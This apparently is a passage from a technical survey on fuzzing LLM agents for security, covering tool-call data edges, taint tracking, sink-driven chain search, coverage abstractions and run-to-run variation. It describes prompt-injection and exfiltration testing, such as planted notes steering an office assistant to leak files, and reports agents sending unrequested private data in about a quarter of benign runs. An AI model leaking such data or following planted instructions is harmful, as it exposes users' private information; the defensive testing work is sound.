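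A data edge records where the value of a call's argument came from. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), the nodes are the user's prompt and each individual call in a run. For each argument of a call, an edge runs to the call from every earlier call that contributed to the argument's value, or from the prompt if the value came from the user. The argument's name labels the edge. The graph cannot contain loops because a call can only use data that already exists. It also suits parallel calls because it needs no order between calls that exchange no data.

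To compare runs, a tester can merge all calls to the same tool into one node. The office assistant's tools have six arguments in total. Each could take its value from the user's request or from any of the four tools, which gives the 30 data edges in the table. Some are unlikely, such as a confirmation from `delete_file` supplying a search query. The edge labels matter because file text in the body of an email may be a leak, while a recipient's address from `search_mail` may mean the sender of an incoming message has chosen where the data goes.

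Testers can find data edges by examining the tools in advance to see which outputs could supply which arguments, or by examining a finished run to see which outputs actually did. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach. It compares the types of each function's outputs with the types of other functions' inputs, then uses a language model to reject pairs that make no sense together. On four test agents with 233 functions in total, human annotators identified 720 genuine dependencies, about 5% of all ordered pairs of functions belonging to the same agent. The automatic method found 653 of them and added 42 false ones.

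A graph this sparse can save a tester many pointless runs. In one of the four agents, Lin and colleagues had confirmed 76 chains of calls that exposed private data. Prompts written to follow the graph covered 75 of these chains within 150 attempts, while prompts that a language model wrote without the graph covered no more than a fifth after 300. The comparison somewhat favours the graph, because their graph-guided system had found all 76 chains.

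Lin and colleagues also ran five existing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with the same underlying model and tools. The tasks were normal ones with no attacker, and each asked the agent to pass on certain items, such as the payment date from a transaction record. The agents completed the intended chain of calls in 11,009 runs. In 2,896 of these (26.31%), they also sent data that the user had not asked to share and the task did not require, such as a card number. The rate ranged from 11.67% for Claude Code to 33.60% for Codex.

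So about three-quarters of the runs completed a chain of this kind without a detected privacy failure. A simple data edge would not have separated these runs from the failures either, because the user had asked for part of the record to be sent. Lin and colleagues had to compare individual fields with the user's request, and they had three language models vote on whether any extra field was necessary. A fuzzer can use data edges to track where information went, but testers still need an oracle to judge whether it should have gone there.

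### Finding data edges in a run

In ordinary programs, a tool can follow a value from one memory location to the next. An agent's model may summarize, translate or reword what it reads, so the text that enters `send_mail` may share no phrase with the file it came from. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe a system called NeuroTaint that looks for such connections in the finished trace. It starts with the cheapest evidence and continues only if it finds none:

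1. Add a unique random string to a tool's output and check whether the string appears in a later argument.
2. Look for partly matching text.
3. Compare the meaning of the output and the argument, using numerical representations of sentences.
4. Repeat that comparison for separate sections of a long document, in case only one paragraph matters.
5. Ask a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the earlier output had been neutral.

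The last check is for influence that leaves no copied content. Suppose a planted note persuades the assistant to delete a file that the user mentioned earlier. The path comes from the user, so a data edge leads from the prompt to `delete_file`, but the note caused the call. A graph that records only data flow would miss the attacker's part in it. Information can also travel through the agent's memory from the read in one session to the email in another, so a tester who starts a new graph for each session would lose the connection.

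Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half with a real connection between an untrusted source and a sensitive call. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, an existing system they describe as treating a path from source to sensitive call as strong evidence that information flowed along it. FIDES raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 connections, so it was right about half the time. NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 connections.

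The gap probably overstates NeuroTaint's advantage, because Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint is meant to detect. FIDES also flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses. The false alarms are more informative here because they show how often a harmless run can contain both a suspicious source and a sensitive call.

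These checks take little time compared with running the agent. NeuroTaint added an average of a quarter of a second per run. Inferred edges can be wrong, which is a larger problem because a false edge that looks new causes the fuzzer to add a useless input to its corpus. Testers who control the simulated files and emails can start by putting random marker strings in them. Markers give almost no false positives but miss anything the model rewords.

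### Working backwards from dangerous operations

Data edges can also help testers choose targets before any run. Ananto and colleagues left open how to pick useful sequences from a large set of tools. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the operations that could do the most damage and searches backwards for tools that could supply them with data.

In the motivating example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, writes it to a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they turn text from an unknown website into running code.

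ChainFuzzer first scans the source code of each tool for five kinds of risky operation: running system commands, executing code, making network requests, querying databases and rendering templates. It marks a tool as a sink, a possible endpoint for an attack, only if the tool's inputs can influence what the operation does. A tool that always runs the same command does not qualify.

It then works back from each sink along two kinds of data edge. A direct edge connects two tools if an output field of one fits an argument of the other, as when a search returns a web address that a download tool accepts. An indirect edge connects a tool that stores content with one that later reads or executes it. Even the office assistant could have an indirect edge, since `search_mail` can return the text of an email that the assistant sent to its own user earlier. These rules produce many chains that no sensible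 task would need, so a language model discards the implausible ones.

The agent may not be able to carry out a plausible chain, so ChainFuzzer tests it. It writes a prompt for a task that should require the chain, runs the agent and compares the trace with the target chain. If the agent skips a step or passes on the wrong value, a language model edits the relevant part of the prompt and ChainFuzzer runs the agent again. ChainFuzzer accepts a prompt once the agent has completed the whole chain in five consecutive runs. It then inserts a test payload, either in the user's request or in outside content that a tool returns, and varies the payload if the first attempt fails.

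Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools in total, using GPT-5.1 as the model. ChainFuzzer marked 199 tools as sinks, extracted 2,388 candidate chains and found stable prompts for 2,213 of them. It reported 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the agents, and 302 of these (82.74%) needed more than one tool. The campaign took 68 hours and 236,000 tool calls.

Wu and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 extracted chains by hand. They found that 714 of the 740 edges were correct, and that 183 of the chains had no incorrect edges. They did not measure how many real chains the extraction method missed.

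To confirm a vulnerability, ChainFuzzer required evidence from the sink. For code execution, database queries and templates, the payload had to reach the operation and produce an observable effect. For network requests, it had to direct the request to an internal or specially designated address. For system commands, it only had to influence the arguments of the function that runs the command. System commands account for 121 of the 365 confirmed vulnerabilities, so about a third were only required to meet the weakest check. ChainFuzzer required five successful runs of the chain of calls, but not of the attack. Wu and colleagues report no confirmation from the agents' developers.

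The figure of 82.74% also depends on how one counts. There are more vulnerabilities than sink tools, so some must end at the same tool, and a developer might remove several by fixing it. Of the 365 vulnerabilities, 225 involved a malicious user and only 140 involved planted content, as in indirect prompt injection.

Without chain extraction, ChainFuzzer found only 63 vulnerabilities, exactly the number that needed a single tool. This is good evidence that testing tools one at a time misses many vulnerabilities, but not that coverage guidance helps, because ChainFuzzer works through a list of target chains rather than keeping inputs that reach new ones. Wu and colleagues did not compare it with a fuzzer that looks for new transitions, so it is unclear how many of the 302 multi-tool vulnerabilities such a fuzzer would have found on the same budget.

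## Reducing arguments and tool outputs to a finite set of states

A fuzzer that looks for new transitions needs a rule for when two calls count as the same. If the rule compares only tool names, an email to a colleague and an email to a stranger count as the same call, and the fuzzer discards an input that makes the agent switch from one to the other. If the rule compares full arguments, changing one word in an email makes the call new. A model rarely writes the same email twice, so the fuzzer treats nearly every run as new and keeps its input.

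Testers need an abstraction function, a rule that maps the endless possible arguments, outputs or states to a finite number of classes. AFL, for example, groups hit counts into buckets, which is easy because numbers have a natural order. Email addresses, file paths and free text have no such order, so testers have to decide which differences matter.

### What VeriGrey compares

Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer builds its feedback signal from a sequence of call labels, and they define a call's label as its name and arguments together. Taken literally, this means that reading the same file from a different offset produces a new sequence, although they call the signal a sequence of tools, which suggests that the fuzzer compares only names.

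Their energy rule rewards new tools, transitions and sequences, but the paper does not specify whether a new tool means a new name or a new label. The main example suggests a new name, because the attack succeeds in a run that calls the web-fetching tool. The paper links to no code that would settle the question. If the fuzzer uses labels throughout, a single unseen argument counts as a new tool, a new transition and a new sequence. Most prompts would then get the maximum of three mutations, and the rule would hardly distinguish between those prompts.

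Tests of Gemini CLI show why a fuzzer needs to compare more than tool names. One attacker goal was to extract private keys from the user's home directory. The agent tried twice to follow the planted instructions and failed, using a different shell command each time, before the attack eventually succeeded. A fuzzer that compares only tool names would record the same shell tool for every attempt. Comparing full commands would distinguish the attempts, but it would also count every harmless directory listing with an extra option as a new state.

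A fuzzer could usefully classify the command by whether it touches files outside the project. Gemini CLI's shell can reach those files but its file tools cannot, so this distinction would capture much of what makes the attack dangerous.

### Splitting one tool into classes

In the office assistant, `send_mail` is the tool that most needs splitting. A tester could divide it into four classes, based on whether the recipient is inside or outside the organisation and whether the email includes content from a file. With `search_mail`, `read_file` and `delete_file`, the graph then has seven nodes instead of four, and 64 possible transitions instead of 25.

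Suppose the assistant reads a file and then sends an email in each of these runs, which the fuzzer observes in order:

| Run | Email | New by tool name | New by class | New by full arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unrelated question to a colleague | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The same question in other words | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | The file's contents to a colleague | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | An unrelated question to a stranger | No | Yes | Yes |
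| 5 | The file's contents to a stranger | No | Yes | Yes |

The fuzzer keeps one input if it compares names, four if it compares classes and five if it compares full arguments. The last two numbers are close only because the table contains a single rewording of the question. With 20 rewordings, the fuzzer would still keep four inputs if it compared classes, but 24 if it compared full arguments.

The abstraction should preserve the steps leading to an attack, because a class that matches only the completed attack adds little to the oracle. Separating only the dangerous case, file content sent to a stranger, from all other emails would use fewer classes and give five nodes and 36 transitions. But the fuzzer would then discard run 4, in which the planted text has already led the assistant to write to an outside address, even though that run is a promising seed for run 5.

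Each extra yes-or-no question about a tool doubles that tool's nodes, and the number of possible transitions grows roughly with the square of the total number of nodes. If the tester asked two such questions about each of the four tools, the assistant's graph would have 16 nodes and 289 possible transitions.

### Classifying what tools return

Arguments record what the agent attempted, but its next step depends on what the tool returned. A simple scheme puts each output in one of four classes: an error, an empty result, untrusted text, or any other success. Untrusted text is any text that someone other than the user could have written, such as an incoming email. A call that returns untrusted text has also succeeded, so the tester has to check for such text before assigning the general success class.

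Fuzzers for network servers already use outputs in this way. A server's reply often depends on earlier messages, and plain AFL doesn't track which state the server is in. *AFLNET* (Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2020) extended AFL to treat the status codes in a server's replies as states.

The AFLNet paper uses an FTP (file transfer) server as its example. The server replies to a valid user name with code 331, which requests a password, and to the right password with 230. AFLNet starts from a recorded session with a successful login and mutates the password. The server then replies with 530, meaning that the user is not logged in, and gives the same reply to later commands until the client quits and gets 221. AFLNet keeps this message sequence because it adds a new node, 530, and new edges from 331 to 530, from 530 to itself and from 530 to 221. It also keeps sequences that reach new branches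 in the server's code.

In one streaming server, AFLNet found an undocumented shortcut between the initial state and the playing state (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024, *AFLNet Five Years Later*). It kept the sequence that took this shortcut and mutated it further until it exposed a critical vulnerability.

The broader evidence for state feedback is mixed. Pham and colleagues compared AFLNet with a network-enabled version of AFL without state feedback, in 20 runs of 24 hours on each server. AFLNet did much better on the FTP server but about the same as AFL on the streaming server, which has fewer useful states and needs shorter message sequences. AFLNet also mutates whole messages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of state feedback.

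According to Meng and colleagues, the method assumes that the same messages always produce the same transitions and that each state can be identified uniquely. The first assumption fails for agents because their runs vary, and the second often fails even for servers. *APFuzz* (2026) notes that some protocols have no response codes and that FTP uses code 200 to acknowledge several different commands. A general success class for tools is ambiguous in the same way, because it covers both a search that finds one email from the user's manager and one that finds fifty from strangers.

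When a server's replies reveal too little about its state, Meng and colleagues suggest changing the server so that it prints an identifier for its current state. Testers who control a simulated environment can do something similar because they know where they planted text. Each tool can write the class of its output to a log that the agent's model never reads. This need not take much code, since the code that separates requests and extracts states from replies came to about 200 lines for four protocols.

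Combining output classes with argument classes enlarges the graph further. Suppose `search_mail` and `read_file` can each return all four classes of output, while `send_mail` and `delete_file` return only success or an error. Since `send_mail` is already split into four argument classes, the office assistant has 18 nodes and 361 possible transitions. A campaign of 100 runs with five calls each produces only 600 transitions, including repeats, so a large share of runs could still count as new near the end of the campaign.

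### Marking the state that matters

Testers can avoid much of this growth by recording one important fact about the run instead of the output of every call. *Ijon* (2020) introduced this approach for ordinary programs, with annotations that let an analyst mark which internal values the fuzzer should track.

Vadayath, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the idea in *AIJon* with a program that moves a player through a maze. The code has branches for moving up, down, left and right, and another for hitting a wall. A fuzzer soon covers all of these, after which a player one step from the goal produces the same coverage as a player at the start. The analyst adds one line to the loop:

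```
IJON_SET(hash_int(x, y));
```

This line adds the player's coordinates to the coverage, so each new position counts as new behaviour and the fuzzer can build on inputs that get further into the maze. Other annotations make the fuzzer favour inputs that raise or lower a chosen variable, or that bring two values closer together.

For the office assistant, a good candidate is whether the agent has already received untrusted text when it makes a call. This splits each of the seven call classes in two, but a run can only move from "before" to "after", and only a search or a file read can cause the change. This leaves 134 possible transitions, compared with 361 when every output class is recorded. If the mark tracks only the planted text, the fuzzer can also ignore any new behaviour in the "before" half, which must come from chance because the agent has not yet read that text.

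Choosing annotations by hand requires reading the source code, which limits how many programs analysts can cover. To avoid this, *SandPuppy*, by Paliath, Trickel and colleagues, selects the variables automatically. Vadayath and colleagues use language models to write the annotations, but a separate analysis or the user still has to identify where the code needs them. In the video game Super Mario Bros., fuzzers with model-written annotations finished 18 levels in about the same time on average as fuzzers with the annotations that came with Ijon. On individual levels, the fuzzers with model-written annotations took from about a third as long to more than four times as long, with only three trials per level.

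Annotations that work well in a game did not reliably help find bugs. On Magma, a benchmark of known bugs in real programs, the annotated fuzzer triggered 16 bugs faster than plain AFL++ and 18 more slowly. Human annotations performed similarly, so the language model was probably not the cause. Vadayath and colleagues found that the extra states often led the fuzzer to spend effort in the wrong places. In one case, the fuzzer had reached a bug's location 4 million times when it first triggered the bug and almost 64 million times by the end of the day, so most of that effort went into a bug it had already found.

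An agent fuzzer with 100 runs has far fewer runs to waste. Testers could reduce the waste by dropping a mark once the attack it was meant to help find has succeeded. The Magma result also means that even a sensible state label needs to be tested by comparing fuzzers with and without it.

### Four ways to assign classes

Testers can build an abstraction function from the tools' declared argument types, hand-written rules about risk, text similarity, or a language model's judgement.

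| Method | What it can wrongly merge | Same label for the same call? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument types and boundary values | A colleague's address and a stranger's, since both are ordinary text | Yes | Almost none |
| Hand-written risk classes | A supplier and an attacker, since both are outside the organisation | Yes | Human time for each kind of argument |
| Clusters of similar text | Two addresses that differ by one letter | Yes, if the clusters stay fixed | A small computation for each call, plus sample calls to form the clusters |
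| A language model | Anything it misreads, including text written to mislead it | Not always | At least one model request for each run |

Tools already declare the types of their arguments, so the cheapest method needs little extra work. *AgentAssay* offers a version of it. It acknowledges that tool coverage ignores how an agent uses a tool, and adds boundary coverage to fill that gap:

```
boundary coverage = boundaries tested / all boundaries
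```

A boundary consists of a tool argument and the smallest and largest values that argument can take. The boundary counts as tested if at least one run used a value within a tolerance of it that the tester chooses. Because the definition combines both extremes into one boundary, it is unclear whether a test suite has to reach both.

Boundary coverage works well for numbers and lists, which have boundary values such as a payment of zero or an empty list of recipients, but all six of the office assistant's arguments are text. For text, *AgentAssay* specifies "representative extremes", and the obvious choices are an empty string and a very long one. An email of ordinary length to a stranger uses neither, so boundary coverage would not capture the behaviour that matters most.

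Hand-written classes can capture that behaviour. A rule can look up a recipient in the staff directory, check whether a path lies in a private folder, or search an email for a marker string that the tester put in a file. These checks are fast and deterministic. Many tools take the same kinds of argument, so one rule for recipients can cover email, chat and calendar invitations. But testers only write classes for risks they have thought of. If they don't consider that the assistant might leak a secret in a search query sent to an outside service, all searches stay in one class.

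Clustering does not require anyone to list the risks in advance. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm then groups the texts whose numbers are close together. But similarity of meaning can be a poor guide to risk. If an agent sends the same text to a colleague and to an attacker whose address imitates the colleague's, the two emails will get almost the same numbers, yet two harmless emails, one about lunch and one about a budget, may land in different clusters. If the tester recalculates the clusters as new runs arrive, old calls can also move to different clusters, and the fuzzer has to recompute its whole coverage record.

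A language model can apply distinctions that are hard to write as rules, such as whether an email reveals something confidential. Hui and colleagues use a language model to match the logs of agent systems to a list of expected behaviours. The main problem for a fuzzer is that rare errors add up over a run. If the model mislabels 2% of calls independently and a run has ten calls, about 18% of runs contain at least one wrong label. Each wrong label can make familiar behaviour look new, which leads the fuzzer to add a useless input to its corpus.

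Storing labels and reusing them for identical calls removes some of this inconsistency, but small changes in wording can still change the label. The arguments and outputs that the labelling model reads may also contain an attacker's text, so planted instructions can influence the label as well as the agent.

For most tools, testers would do best to start with exact rules and use a language model only for questions that rules cannot answer, such as whether an email contains a reworded passage from a file.

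### Turning states into a percentage

Once a tester has an abstraction function, counting distinct states is easy. *AgentAssay* goes further and converts the count into a coverage score. It defines an agent's state as its position in the workflow, the current values of its variables, and a hash of the recent conversation, which is a short code computed from the text. An abstraction function reduces these states to a finite set. If a test suite has reached n abstract states, then

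```
state coverage = 1 − e^(−n/λ)
```

where e is about 2.718 and λ is the number of abstract states that the tester expects for this kind of agent. The score rises quickly at first and then levels off, so the first 50 states add more than the next 50.

*AgentAssay* leaves the choice of abstraction open and recommends setting λ from experience. The result depends heavily on both:

| Value of λ | Score with 50 states | Score with 100 states |
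|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | 99% |
| 50 | 63% | 86% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 39% |

A suite that has reached 50 states can score anywhere from 22% to 92%, depending on λ, the number of states the tester expected. Even if λ is exactly right and the suite has reached every state, the formula gives 63%, so the score is not the share of states covered. A tester can also raise the score by dividing the existing states more finely, without running a new test. The abstraction therefore has to discard or simplify the conversation hash, because changing a single word changes the hash and creates a new state.

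None of this affects which inputs a fuzzer keeps, since that depends only on whether a run reached a new abstract state. The constant λ becomes a problem when testers use the percentage to compare two agents or to decide when to stop testing. Reporting the number of states together with the abstraction that produced them would be more informative.

### Grading how much of a call is right

*Lightweight Tool Probing* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures arguments against what a task requires instead of sorting them into classes. The paper mainly proposes a way to help agents use unfamiliar tools. A model tries the tools in a sandbox before any task, stores the raw responses, and later receives short excerpts from them. To see where this helps, the researchers score each run on three increasingly strict tests, applied to every requirement the user has stated so far.

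Suppose the user asks the office assistant to find a meeting time in a file and email it to Anna. The requirement to send the email would pass the tests as follows:

1. Response: `send_mail` returns a result that is neither empty nor an error.
2. Argument: the call also meets the constraints that can be checked directly, such as having Anna's address as the recipient.
3. Binding: every argument that matters also has a source in the trace, such as a meeting time that came from `read_file`.

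A run's score on each test is the share of requirements that pass. On 795 multi-turn tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash without any help averaged 0.843 for responses, 0.788 for arguments and 0.594 for bindings. The largest drop came at bindings, where the agent has to carry the right value from one call to another.

Mao and colleagues also tested how well each score separates successful runs from failed ones. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half, so a score with no predictive value gets 0.5. Across six models, argument scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. For every model, they matched or beat response scores and beat the stricter binding scores. Checking arguments therefore added information beyond checking that a call worked, but the extra detail in the binding scores did not improve the separation further.

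The averages are a poor way to rank whole methods. RSIAgent, which Mao and colleagues compared with their own method, had slightly higher averages on all three scores but completed 44.38% of tasks, against 49.75% for tool probing. The scores also depend on annotations of each task's requirements, which language models drafted. The scores predict whether an agent completes its user's task, which is different from whether an attack succeeds.

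Still, testers could apply the same three tests to an attacker's goal. Suppose the goal is to send a secret file to an outside address. If an input gets the agent to email that address without the secret, it passes the response and argument tests but fails the binding test. A fuzzer could keep that input as partial progress even if the agent has sent such emails before. Campaigns on AgentDojo have few attacker goals, so testers could realistically write the requirements by hand.

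The sandbox stage could also help with output classes. Mao and colleagues' stored responses include errors. They withhold these from the agent, but a tester could use them to learn what each tool's failures look like. One collection of stored responses took 80 trial sessions and 5.14 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) to produce 352 records.

A graded score measures progress only along routes the tester has listed. If the agent leaks the secret through a calendar invitation and the requirements mention only email, the run scores zero on all three tests. A fuzzer that also looks for new classes of calls could still keep that input if the abstraction separates the invitation from harmless ones.

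## Measuring coverage when one input gives different runs

All the signals described so far compare a run with earlier runs, which works well if an input always leads to the same run. But the same planted text can lead an agent to make different tool calls on different runs, so a new transition may not be caused by the latest mutation.

AFL measures this problem with a stability score, the percentage of recorded edges that behave consistently. When AFL finds an input with new coverage, it briefly reruns that input and marks the edges that change between runs as unstable. The AFL++ documentation warns that if the score gets too low, the fuzzer has difficulty telling the meaningful effects of changing an input from "phantom" effects that would have occurred anyway. The AFL++ FAQ describes scores above 90% as usually fine and above 80% as acceptable, and says fuzzers can still find bugs at anything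 above 20%.

An agent can score badly on this measure even if it is mostly consistent. Suppose a user asks the office assistant to look up a meeting time and email it to Anna. In nine of ten runs, the assistant searches the mailbox, reads a file and sends the email. In the tenth, the search already returns the time, so the assistant skips the file. The ten runs contain five different transitions, but only start→search and send→end occur every time. Stability is therefore 40%, although nine of the runs were identical. The frequencies are more informative. Those two transitions occur in 100% of runs, search→read and read→send in 90%, and search→send in 10%.

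### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation comes from the model. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software that runs it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At temperature 0, it should always pick the most likely one.

Tools also add variation, since a web search can return different pages from one day to the next and a slow service may time out. Earlier runs can also leave state behind. If the assistant sends an email and nobody resets the mailbox, a search in the next run may return that email. Conventional fuzzers have the same problem when they save time by testing many inputs in one process. AFL++'s *Best practices* advises against this for programs that are stable only when restarted for each input. Leftover state is especially harmful because each run then depends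 on earlier ones, so repeated runs no longer measure the same thing.

The last source of variation is the judge, if testers use a language model to label calls or decide whether a run succeeded. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated whole agent runs three times and, separately, repeated only the judging three times on fixed traces. For GPT-5.4, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points across full repeats and 0.95 across repeated judgements. For Kimi 2.6, the figures were 0.70 and 0.79. Three repeats give only rough estimates, and the GPT-5.4 figures come from different settings, but repeated judgements appear to vary about as much as full repeats.

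*AgentAssay* warns that a model provider can also distort results by updating the model partway through a test, or by answering repeated requests from a cache, which makes the agent look more consistent than it is.

### How much tool calls vary in practice

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models at temperature 1.0, ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as searching emails and scheduling meetings. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so the differences between runs came from the models.

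To compare two runs, Yagubyan counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of tool names into the other. Dividing this count by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. For example, if one run calls search, read, send and another calls search, search, read, send, they differ by one insertion and the longer has four calls, so the score is 0.75. The average score was 0.87. A comparable score for arguments averaged only 0.69, partly because two runs that call different tools at the same step score zero for that step.

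In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 factual questions at temperature 0.7. Each agent could search a fixed set of documents, retrieve one, or give its answer.

| Model | Tasks | Average number of different sequences in ten runs | Reruns that would look new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o | 19 assistant tasks | 1.6 | 7% |
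| GPT-4o-mini | 19 assistant tasks | 1.8 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19 assistant tasks | 2.2 | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 assistant tasks | 3.3 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 200 questions | 2.3 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 200 questions | 2.4 | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 200 questions | 3.2 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 200 questions | 4.2 | 36% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. If the record is empty, the first run on an input always gives a new sequence. An average of 2.2 distinct sequences in ten runs therefore means that a fuzzer that records whole sequences would count 1.2 of the nine reruns, or 13%, as new, even though the input is the same.

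Longer tasks make this worse. Mehta also ran the models five times on each of 50 software tasks, with an agent whose only tool was a command shell. Claude took 53 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 18% of the mean, while Llama's standard deviation was 69% of its mean. Every call has the same name, so a sequence of names shows only how many calls the agent made. A fuzzer that records sequences of names would therefore count most reruns as new, while one that records transitions would find almost nothing new after the first run.

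These experiments use models from 2025 or earlier, and none includes planted instructions. Yagubyan found more variation on vague requests than on precise ones, with 2.4 sequences per task, and text that contradicts the user's request may well have a similar effect. Figures for newer models mostly concern success rates. *I-PTC* (2026) ran 240 tasks three times and found standard deviations in accuracy from 0.2 percentage points for GPT 5.4 to 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 in its tool-only setting. A small standard deviation is weak evidence of consistent tool calls, because average accuracy over 240 tasks can stay stable while individual runs change.

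### Coverage as a probability

In an ordinary program, an input either covers an edge or does not. For an agent, it makes more sense to ask how likely the edge is. If a transition occurs with probability p each time the agent runs on an input, and the runs are independent, then

```
chance of seeing it at least once in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every run misses it. Rare transitions take many runs to find:

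| Chance per run | Chance in 5 runs | Chance in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 299 |

A transition that occurs in 5% of runs takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, which is more than half of Zhang and colleagues' budget for a campaign. If a transition has not appeared in ten runs, its probability could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The counts of different sequences in the previous table are therefore lower bounds on the number the agents can produce.

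Whether a 5% chance matters depends on what the tester wants to know. An attacker who can plant the same text on 59 web pages needs only one of them to work, while a developer who wants the agent to follow a procedure reliably needs it to succeed consistently. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured both occasional and consistent success for coding agents that each attempted 500 tasks ten times. One of them, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Testers looking for vulnerabilities should count a transition as covered if it appears in at least one run, and report the number of runs.

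The formula works only for transitions whose probability a tester can estimate. Behaviour that no run has ever shown requires other methods.

### New behaviour that the mutation did not cause

Random variation between an agent's runs can produce the phantom effects described in AFL++'s warning. Suppose the record lacks ten transitions, and each has an independent 2% chance of appearing in any run, regardless of the planted text. The chance that a run contains at least one of them, and so looks new even if the mutation had no effect, is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

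False discoveries become rarer over time when coverage counts transitions, because each transition is new only once. Over 100 runs, these ten transitions would produce about eight false discoveries. There is no practical limit when coverage counts whole sequences, since every extra search or retry can create a new one.

This problem can affect Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer, because it runs each mutated prompt only once and never reruns one to check the result. A prompt that it keeps by chance gets up to three mutations, so each false discovery can use up three of the 100 runs.

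A single trace in which the assistant sends an email straight after a search is enough to show that it can do so. Likewise, a successful attack is a finding even if it works only once in fifty attempts. The error is to assume that the latest mutation caused the behaviour and then build on that mutation.

### What confirmation throws away

The obvious remedy is to rerun an input before accepting its new coverage. Conventional fuzzers often run an input repeatedly. *MUZZ* (2020), a paper on fuzzing multithreaded programs, describes a workflow that runs each new input a set number of times before evaluating it.

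libFuzzer, the fuzzer of the LLVM compiler project, has had a strict experimental version. According to LLVM's *[libFuzzer] Handle unstable edges by using minimum hit counts*, it runs an input three times in total if the first run shows something new, and then uses the lowest hit count from the three runs. An edge missing from any run gets a count of zero. In the accompanying test, LLVM's *handle unstable*, three functions that count as covered in normal mode no longer do so under this rule.

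For agents, such a rule would discard most of what testers are looking for. A transition with a 5% chance per run appears in both extra runs only once in 400 cases. Under a more lenient rule, testers might rerun the input five times and accept the transition if it reappears at least once, but they would still reject it 77% of the time.

The lenient rule isn't very selective either. A background transition with a 2% chance of appearing in each run reappears in at least one of five reruns about 10% of the time, compared with 23% for the 5% transition. The reruns also reduce the number of prompts that can be tested. If 18% of runs look new and each of those needs five more, testing one mutated prompt takes 1.9 runs on average, so 100 runs are enough for only about 52 prompts.

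Confirmation has a more basic weakness: it shows that a transition recurs, but not what caused it. A transition that is just as common without the mutation can therefore pass every check. To learn whether the mutation made the transition more likely, the tester also has to rerun the original prompt.

### Reducing variation at its source

Testers can remove most of the variation from tools by simulating them and resetting the simulated files and mailboxes before every run. Recording real outputs and replaying them is less suitable for fuzzing, because a successful mutation leads the agent to make a new call, for which the recording has no output. Even perfect simulation leaves the model's own variation, which accounts for all the variation Yagubyan measured.

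Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation between runs but does not always eliminate it. Mehta tested this on 20 questions with five runs each. From temperature 0.7 to 0, the average number of different sequences fell from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 1.6 to 1.4 for GPT-5 and from 3.3 to 2.3 for Llama. Some randomness remains because computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

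One changed token can then alter the rest of the run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview in a minimal scaffold and found that two runs typically first differed at token 5 with normal settings and at token 56 with temperature 0. Two temperature-0 runs of another model shared their first 93 tokens, after which the model planned to search for a piece of code in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and ended with a faulty patch, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

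Temperature 0 also changes the agent under test. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature in that scaffold and 20.4% at temperature 0. A harmful transition that occurs in 5% of normal runs could disappear at temperature 0, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the agent is safe. A service may also not apply the setting as expected. Mehta's first runs of Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 0.7 were over 99% identical, until he changed a second sampling setting. Testers should therefore fuzz an agent with the settings its users will have, and use temperature 0 mainly to investigate a particular failure.

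A tester could instead record the conversation and the state of the environment just before the agent reads the planted text, and start every mutated run from there. In Yagubyan's experiment, 60% of first differences between runs occurred within the first two steps. If the agent in an injection test has not read the planted text by then, the mutation cannot have caused those differences. Starting from the recorded point would also reduce the number of model requests per run. The results would depend on the recorded opening, so it would be wise to use several.

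Ignoring unstable transitions altogether is usually a mistake. AFL++ recommends excluding unstable code only if it does not handle the input, because a 90% stable program with full coverage is better than a fully stable one that ignores 10% of its edges. For the office assistant, a tester might reasonably merge repeated searches into one, but dropping read→send because it varies would remove the transition most likely to reveal a leak.

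### Control runs

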